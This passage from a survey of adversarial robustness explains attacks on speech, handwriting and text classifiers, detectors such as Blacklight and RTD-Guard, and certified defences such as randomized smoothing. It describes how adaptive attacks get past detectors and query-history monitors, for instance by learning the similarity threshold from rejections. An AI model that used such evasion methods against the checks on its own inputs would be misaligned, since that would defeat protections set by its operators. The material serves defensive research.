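They tested three codecs with small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The table shows Whisper's word error rate under untargeted attacks, with two ordinary compression formats for comparison. Without an attack or a codec, the rate was 5.3%. The caps are on a scale where the loudest sample in the recording is 1:

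| Filter | Attack that ignores the filter, cap of 0.001 | Standard adaptive attack, cap of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% (ordinary attack) |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The last three rows are suspicious because an attacker who knew about the codec and could make changes five times as large did less damage than one who ignored it. The problem was the attack, which used the straight-through estimator. Prescott and colleagues found that it barely raised the recognizer's loss.

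They then replaced the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries, in which closer entries count for more:

weight of an entry ∝ exp( −distance² / τ )

With τ = 0.1, the first codebook in the example turns 0.83 into 0.84 and 0.86 into 0.87. The output now changes with the attacker's input, so the gradient is no longer zero. The program gradually lowered τ during the attack, which brought the average closer to the real codec's choice. The researchers measured the final errors using the real codec.

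This attack caused many more errors with small and moderate numbers of codebooks, and most of the advantage of using a moderate number disappeared. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the attack for each codec, so even these results may overstate how much protection the codecs give.

The study shows that a strong result against one adaptive attack doesn't establish that a defense is robust, as image researchers had already learned. It doesn't directly test *WaveGuard*'s argument about transcripts, because its attacks are untargeted and only have to cause errors somewhere in the transcript. Prescott and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work.

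### Random copies of a pen path

Yamashita and Iwana (2024) proposed test-time augmentation as a defense for online handwriting. In test-time augmentation, the recognizer reads several slightly altered copies of a pen path and combines the results. The copies might have shifted points or a different writing speed. If an attack makes the recognizer read a 4 as a 9 on only two of five copies, a majority vote still gives 4.

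This should help most against attacks that depend on exact point positions. An attacker who knows what kinds of copies the recognizer makes can average the gradient over them, as speech researchers did with simulated rooms. Only a test with such an attack would show how much protection remains. Tamura and colleagues' temporal editing might also still work, because shifting the remaining points in each copy does not restore a deleted one.

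### Finding the replaced words

A text detector can look for signs that someone has replaced words. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network from the language model ELECTRA, without further training. The network already learned to pick out replaced words during ELECTRA's training, in which another network replaced some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives.

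The detector scores how out of place each word piece seems and hides the five most suspicious pieces. It then runs the classifier on both versions of the text and squares the change in the classifier's confidence in the original label. If the result is above 0.09, meaning the confidence changed by more than 0.3, the detector raises an alarm.

An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in one news report, and the classifier labelled the report "World" with a confidence of 0.54. With the suspicious pieces hidden, the classifier chose the correct label, "Sci/Tech", with a confidence of 0.96. Its confidence in "World" had therefore fallen to at most 0.04, a squared change of at least 0.25.

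Zhu and colleagues tested a detector against four word substitution attacks on three collections of news reports and reviews. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts, the detector caught 96% to 100% of the attacked ones. A simpler detector, which uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how unlikely a text is, caught 14% to 70%.

A false alarm rate of 10% would be hard to manage in practice. If 100 of 100,000 posts contained attacks, the detector would catch about 98 of them but also flag nearly 10,000 harmless posts. An operator could reduce false alarms with a stricter threshold but would miss more attacks.

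Replacements such as "leiter" are also easy to detect, which may partly explain the high scores. But the detector did just as well on attacked texts that followed the stricter limits of Morris and colleagues, and people found those texts more natural.

None of the four attacks was designed to evade the detector, so these results are comparable to *WaveGuard*'s before the adaptive test. An adaptive attacker would search for words that mislead the classifier but that the detector does not flag as out of place. This might be difficult, because few acceptable synonyms may do both, but Zhu and colleagues do not report trying it. Their detector also needs a model trained on the language of the text.

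### Causing false alarms

An attacker may also want a detector to raise too many alarms, so that the people who check the alarms stop trusting it. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested this on three text detectors. The first deletes each word in turn and examines how the classifier's scores change. The second replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence falls. The third adds a fixed perturbation to the input and checks whether the label changes.

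The attack inserts words that fit the context and keeps those that make the detector more likely to raise an alarm while leaving the classifier's label correct. It needs the confidence scores of both systems. Across four text collections, the detectors' accuracy fell by 39, 62 and 39 percentage points on average, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate. Short texts were the easiest to attack.

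Rusert also showed three people each text with both systems' labels and asked them to judge whether an attack was taking place. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts from an ordinary attack, but on only 41% of texts designed to cause false alarms.

Rusert counts these alarms as false because the classifier's answer is still right, so a moderator who investigates finds nothing to correct. That label is debatable, since someone did tamper with the texts. The study shows that an attacker can manipulate these detectors, but not that an attack can fool the classifier and escape detection at the same time.

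Rusert's first remedy was to use the classifier's confidence to decide when to trust an alarm, because an ordinary attack usually leaves the classifier unsure. With a cutoff of about 0.9, the synonym detector's accuracy on the manipulated news reports rose from 35% to 83%, while its accuracy on ordinary attacks fell from 97% to 89%. The test used texts made before the remedy existed, and an attacker who knew about it could try to lower the classifier's confidence slightly without changing the label. Retraining one of the detectors on manipulated texts helped much less. When Rusert attacked the retrained versions, their accuracy was 12% to 16%, compared with 3% to 11% without retraining.

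### Watching the history of queries

A black-box attacker who tests many small changes sends the model a long series of nearly identical inputs. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed recording past queries and looking for such a series. This kind of detector looks for the search for an adversarial example, so it doesn't have to recognize the finished example.

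*Blacklight* (2020) made the comparison fast enough for a busy service. It rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping runs of pixels, and computes a short code for each run. Changing one pixel affects only the codes of the runs that contain it, so two nearly identical images share most of their codes. *Blacklight* keeps 50 codes per image and rejects a query if more than 25 of its codes match those of an earlier query.

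Its designers tested adaptive attacks by adding noise to the queries, rotating and shifting the images, and spacing the queries further apart. The detector still caught every successful attack. They also considered an attacker who stops after each rejection and waits for the system to clear its records. With one reset a day, the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated *Blacklight* in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. Each rejection gives the attacker information about how similar queries can be before the detector flags them, and their method uses this information to adjust later queries. It raised the success rates of six existing attacks against *Blacklight* from 0% to between 81% and 99% on CIFAR-10, and from 0% to between 38% and 100% on ImageNet. One of the attacks needed about 1,540 queries on CIFAR-10,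 compared with about 900 against an undefended model. The extra queries would cost less than a dollar at typical prices. A stricter similarity threshold more than quadrupled false alarms, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

*Blacklight* had therefore passed more adaptive tests than most of the speech and text detectors underwent, but it still failed. Researchers who test their own defense can only try the attacks they think of.

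Detectors that look for similar queries in a user's history seem well suited to text, because TextFooler begins by deleting one word at a time and so sends many almost identical queries. In a small test by Feng and colleagues on 100 texts and a BERT classifier, one such detector, *Blacklight*, reduced TextFooler's success rate from 100% to 0%. When they adapted the attack using the same general strategy as for images, it succeeded against Blacklight 78% of the time.

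The adapted attack changed 20% of the words on average, near the top of the range that Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler itself. It also inserted and removed words and spaces to make the queries less alike. Feng and colleagues do not report checking whether the texts kept their meaning. The result, which they call preliminary, suggests that the detector fails on text for the same reason as on images, but that evading it may require more visible changes.

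*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) acknowledges that comparing a new query with individual earlier ones is too weak against adaptive attacks, and that innocent queries can be similar by chance. Attackers can also leave the detector fewer queries to examine. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses results from earlier queries to attack text classifiers with far fewer new ones.

Checking query history does not protect against an attacker who crafts the input on a surrogate model and sends it once. This limits the defense's value for image classifiers, where the best attacks transfer well. It could be more useful for speech recognizers, because an attacker who wants the recognizer to output a particular sentence can seldom rely on transfer and may have to query the target many times.

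## Whether proofs of robustness carry over

Many of the filters and detectors passed their designers' own tests and then failed against a stronger attack. Certified robustness is meant to end that cycle by proving mathematically that no change within a stated limit alters the model's output on a given input. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the limit. Surviving known attacks is much weaker evidence because, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it shows only that a specific attack failed.

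Each proof covers a single input, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the label provably stays the same within a given distance. Most methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify a safe input. Exact methods always determine whether an input is safe, but by 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and ImageNet networks need far more.

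### Voting over noisy images

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common label is the answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that this vote can't change within a distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius, an L2 distance from the original image, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. The classifier gives the most common label to a share pA of the noisy copies and the second most common to a share pB. Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. About 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

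With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof rests on how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud moves by d, but most of it still covers the same ground. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. It is a linear one, whose boundary runs at right angles to the direction of the attack. Its share for the correct label falls from pA to

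Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ )

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50% at worst, where the vote could flip. These limits hold for every classifier with the same starting share, so the program can calculate them without any information about the network inside.

Randomized smoothing has to estimate pA, which takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, the test shows only that pA is at least 0.993, so the radius can't exceed about 2.46σ.

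These were their results on ImageNet, with the noise level chosen separately for each radius:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, even from a classifier trained on noisy images.

### How far 0.64 goes

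An attacker who spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can change each pixel by 0.023, or about 6 grey levels out of 255, which is invisible in practice. But the certificate doesn't cover flipping even one pixel from black to white, because that is a distance of 1. The attacks on black-and-white digits flipped up to seven pixels.

In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same distance allows a change of less than half a grey level in each of the 150,528 numbers. An attacker who changes only 100 of them can move each by about 16 levels. In the ImageNet ranking for adversarially trained models, an attacker can move every number by 4 levels, an L2 distance of up to 6.1, which is twice the largest radius in the table. The certified accuracies are lower than the ranking's 62.1% and cover a smaller total change, but they hold against every possible attack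 of that size.

High-resolution photographs may do somewhat better than this suggests. Cohen and colleagues note that they remain recognizable under stronger noise, so a defender can raise σ and certify a larger radius.

The theorem also applies to pen paths, because they are lists of numbers. A defender could add noise to the coordinates and take a vote over the possible characters. The certificate would cover small shifts of the points but few changes to pen timing. With coordinates scaled from −1 to 1, the edit that left the earlier six-point path looking the same has an L2 distance of about 0.85, beyond the certified radius of 0.64. Covering changes to pen timing requires a certificate defined over insertions and deletions.

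### Random edits in place of noise

Gaussian noise doesn't suit words, because words are discrete. Adding it to their embeddings has the same drawback as adversarial training on embeddings, since the certificate would mostly cover vectors that don't match any text an attacker could type.

In 2020, Ye, Gong and Liu proposed SAFER, which replaces the noise with random synonyms. It makes many copies of a text, swaps each word in them for a random one from that word's list of similar words, and picks the most common label among the copies. As with images, the proof depends on how much the possible copies of the original and altered texts overlap. Suppose "dull" and "slow" each have a list of ten words and share nine of them. If an attacker changes "dull" to "slow", 90% of the random copies could also have come from the original text, so the winning label's share of the vote can fall by at most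 10 percentage points.

If the label starts with 75% of the votes and every swap has the same overlap, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| Words the attacker replaces | Overlap between the two sets of copies | Lowest possible share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% |
| 3 | 73% | 48% |

For a classifier with two labels, the proof holds for two replacements but not for three. Like image smoothing, it treats the network as a black box, so it works as well for BERT as for an LSTM.

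SAFER's proofs cover only the words on its lists. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) object that most certified text defenses unrealistically assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. One answer is to hide random words instead of replacing them. If a program hides 70% of the words in each copy of a text, a single altered word is visible in only 30% of the copies, so it can change at most 30% of the votes, whatever the new word is. The classifier must then label each copy using only the remaining 30% of the words.

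Text-CRS (2023) extended smoothing to other edits, using a different kind of randomness for each of replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words. This brings the certificate closer to what spammers do, since adding words was one of their earliest tricks. The certificate still doesn't cover free paraphrasing, which can change most of the words and their order at once.

A text certificate can also cover too many substitutions. If a synonym list contains words that reverse the meaning of a sentence, the proof guarantees that the classifier will give both versions the same label, even when a reader would label them differently.

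### Intervals carried through the network

Interval bound propagation calculates bounds on a model's scores instead of using random samples. For each number in a word's embedding, it finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its permitted synonyms. It then calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer could produce from those ranges. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no combination of permitted synonyms can change the answer.

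Take the text "truly lovely film" and a linear classifier that scores each word as

2 × first number − second number

and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. Each word has one synonym, and all the embeddings are invented:

| Word | Synonym | Range of first number | Range of second number | Lowest score from the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly (0.2, 0.1) | really (0.3, 0.2) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
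| lovely (0.8, 0.1) | nice (0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.1 | 0.5 |
| film (0.1, 0.1) | movie (0.0, 0.1) | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

To get the lowest score, the program takes the bottom of the first range, which has a positive weight, and the top of the second, which has a negative weight. For "lovely" this gives 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. The three minimums add up to 0.6, so all eight versions of the text are positive. The method handles the earlier 20-word review, which has about 10¹⁹ versions, just as easily.

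The bound is looser than it needs to be. The pair (0.3, 0.1) that gave 0.5 belongs to neither "lovely" nor "nice", whose scores are 1.5 and 0.9. The lowest total for any real version is 1.1. If the classifier required a total above 0.8, the intervals would fail to certify this text even though every version would pass. Each layer of a deep network loosens the bounds further in this way, and the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

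Developers therefore train the network to keep its intervals narrow, which reduces its accuracy. In tests in *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), interval training lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%, and a bidirectional LSTM's from 89.1% to 77.6%. A related method, ARC, uses intervals for a wider range of edits, but Bouri and Saoud report that it degrades significantly beyond two substitutions.

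### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud try to avoid this loss of accuracy by limiting how fast the network's output can change. Their growth bound matrix contains a number Mᵢⱼ for each output i and each input number j. The rate at which output i changes with input j never exceeds Mᵢⱼ, whatever the text. If an attacker changes each input number by δⱼ, output i can therefore change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ|

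If an output changes by at most 2 per unit change in one input number and by at most 1 per unit change in another, then changes of 0.1 and 0.2 can move it by at most 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the correct label leads by 1.0 and the same limit applies to its only rival, the lead can't fall below 0.2, so the label can't change. Training adds the entries of the matrix to the loss, which pushes them down.

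In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues added a second bound, on how fast those rates can themselves change. It adds this term to the limit, where Tᵢⱼₖ bounds the curvature:

½ · Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ · |δⱼ| · |δₖ|

If every T is 1, the limit in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.445. The first bound already holds for every input, so adding a positive term only loosens it, although Bouri and colleagues describe their certificate as tighter. Any benefit must come from training, which also penalizes curvature and so makes the network smoother.

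They tested it on IMDB film reviews, which have two labels, and on questions from Yahoo! Answers, which have ten topics. The table gives the results for a convolutional network. The attack, PSO, searches for combinations of word replacements:

| Training | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, attacked | Yahoo, unaltered | Yahoo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 1.4% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
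| Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Both growth bounds | 79.4% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% |

Bouri and colleagues call the 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but it isn't certified in the usual sense. They ran the attack on 1,000 texts that the network already labelled correctly and counted how many kept their label. A better attack might lower the figure. They do not report the share of texts for which their formula proves the label safe, so the experiment shows only resistance to three known attacks.

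The comparison with the other rows may also be uneven. The network labels only 63.3% of Yahoo questions correctly to begin with, so 90.7% of those is about 57% of all questions. The 84.3% for the growth bound matrix on IMDB also appears in the 2025 paper, so at least some of the older figures probably come from earlier experiments. If those experiments counted all test texts, the growth bound matrix, at 67.3%, did better on Yahoo than its successor. On IMDB, how much accuracy the new method lost depended on the network. The LSTM kept 88.4% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 92.4% under the same attack.

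### A hundred copies, a hundred transcripts

Gaussian noise can be added to audio, so randomized smoothing carries over directly to speech systems that return a label. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applied it to systems that identify who is speaking. The certificate covers only changes bounded in L2 distance, but the defense also did well in tests against attacks that limit the change to each sample of the waveform.

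Choosing a transcript by majority vote is harder than choosing an image label, because noisy copies of the same recording rarely produce the same transcript. When Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, added noise to a recording 100 times, the recognizer typically produced 100 different transcripts with one vote each.

They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a program that speech researchers had built to combine the output of several recognizers. ROVER lines up the transcripts by the timing of their words and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose five noisy copies give

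- turn on the right
- turn of the light
- burn on the light
- turn on a light
- turn on the lied

No two transcripts agree and none is correct, but the vote at each position gives "turn on the light".

Olivier and Raj tested this on DeepSpeech 2, which had a word error rate of 9.7% without noise. These are the rates on unattacked speech once the defense adds its noise:

| Method | Noise of σ = 0.01 | Noise of σ = 0.02 |
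|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Vote on whole transcripts, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Vote on words, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Recognizer trained on noisy speech, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| Recognizer trained on noisy speech, vote on words | 9% | 12% |

Training on noisy speech helped more than voting did, but the combination was best.

They then ran adaptive attacks on 100 recordings, averaging the gradient over 16 noisy copies. Carlini and Wagner's method needed an added sound with about 1/22 of the speech's amplitude to make the undefended recognizer output a chosen sentence. Against the trained defense with the stronger noise, it needed about two fifths of the speech's amplitude, which anyone would hear. Olivier and Raj's conclusion that their strongest defense resists all attacks that use inaudible noise is broader than their untargeted results support. An added sound with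 about 1/32 of the speech's amplitude, which they would class as hard to hear, raised the defended recognizer's word error rate from 14% to 46%. The same attack raised the undefended recognizer's rate to 89%.

All of those results are empirical. Olivier and Raj also proved a theorem, by turning the transcript into a yes-or-no question: is the word error rate against a reference sentence below some threshold k? If the answer is yes for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, it remains yes for more than half of them after any change within

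R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p))

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.013. Spread over the 160,000 samples of a ten-second recording, that is roughly one step of a 16-bit sound file per sample. The guarantee also allows some wrong words. With k = 20%, one word of a ten-word command could change, which can be enough to reverse the instruction.

Olivier and Raj show that a proof of robustness for transcripts is possible in principle and that smoothing helps in practice. They didn't certify any actual transcripts, because each certificate would have required tens of thousands of runs of a large recognizer.

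### Later certificates for sound

Later researchers produced actual certificates by choosing systems with fewer possible outputs. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a small network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes of spoken keywords. Using 10,000 noisy copies of each recording, they certified the correct label within some nonzero distance of the recording for about 92% of 5,074 test clips.

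At the strongest noise level, the median certificate covered added sound with up to about 1/2,000 of the speech's amplitude. The attack that made Whisper large get a third of its words wrong was about 20 times stronger. But the model may be safer than the certificates show. The median radius was 3.2σ, the largest that can be proved with 10,000 copies, so for at least half of the certified clips the model must have given nearly every copy the same label. Accuracy hardly fell as the noise increased, which suggests that larger changes could have been certified with more noise.

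Park and colleagues mainly warn that two audio certificates with the same radius can mean different things. A radius of 0.008 was 84 decibels below the signal for keywords but 91 decibels below it for environmental sounds, whose longer clips contain more energy. It also matters where the program adds the noise. Adding it to the processed frequency features certified 68.4% of the environmental clips, while adding it to the waveform certified 65.5%. The higher figure isn't evidence of a safer system, because a certificate for the features guarantees nothing about a change of a given size to the waveform.

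*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) certifies the robustness of a system that holds spoken conversations. The method adds noise to the features that an audio codec extracts from the user's speech, and a separate judge sorts each reply into one of a fixed set of meanings. Voting over meanings avoids the problem of noisy copies producing many different transcripts, but the wording of the reply can still change.

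Shamsaie and Modarressi used 1,000 noisy copies and certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5 in feature space. The procedure could not have certified a radius above 0.616, because σ was 0.25 and the limit is 2.46σ even when all the copies agree. They calculated that this maximum corresponds to sound about 26 decibels below the level at which a listener might begin to hear it. Their attacks used sound up to that audible level, about 20 times the amplitude of the certified maximum, and hijacked the undefended system in 91.7% of trials. Training with the same noise cut this to 8.3%, but in a version that takes no vote among noisy copies and has no certificate. They keep the two results separate and call the certificate a floor.

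A waveform certificate gives no protection against resynthesized speech. A certificate on features might cover some of it, because two recordings that sound alike could have similar features even when their waveforms are far apart. But its radius would have to be large enough to cover such changes, and the resynthesis attack on Whisper changed the features it worked on by up to a tenth of their overall size.
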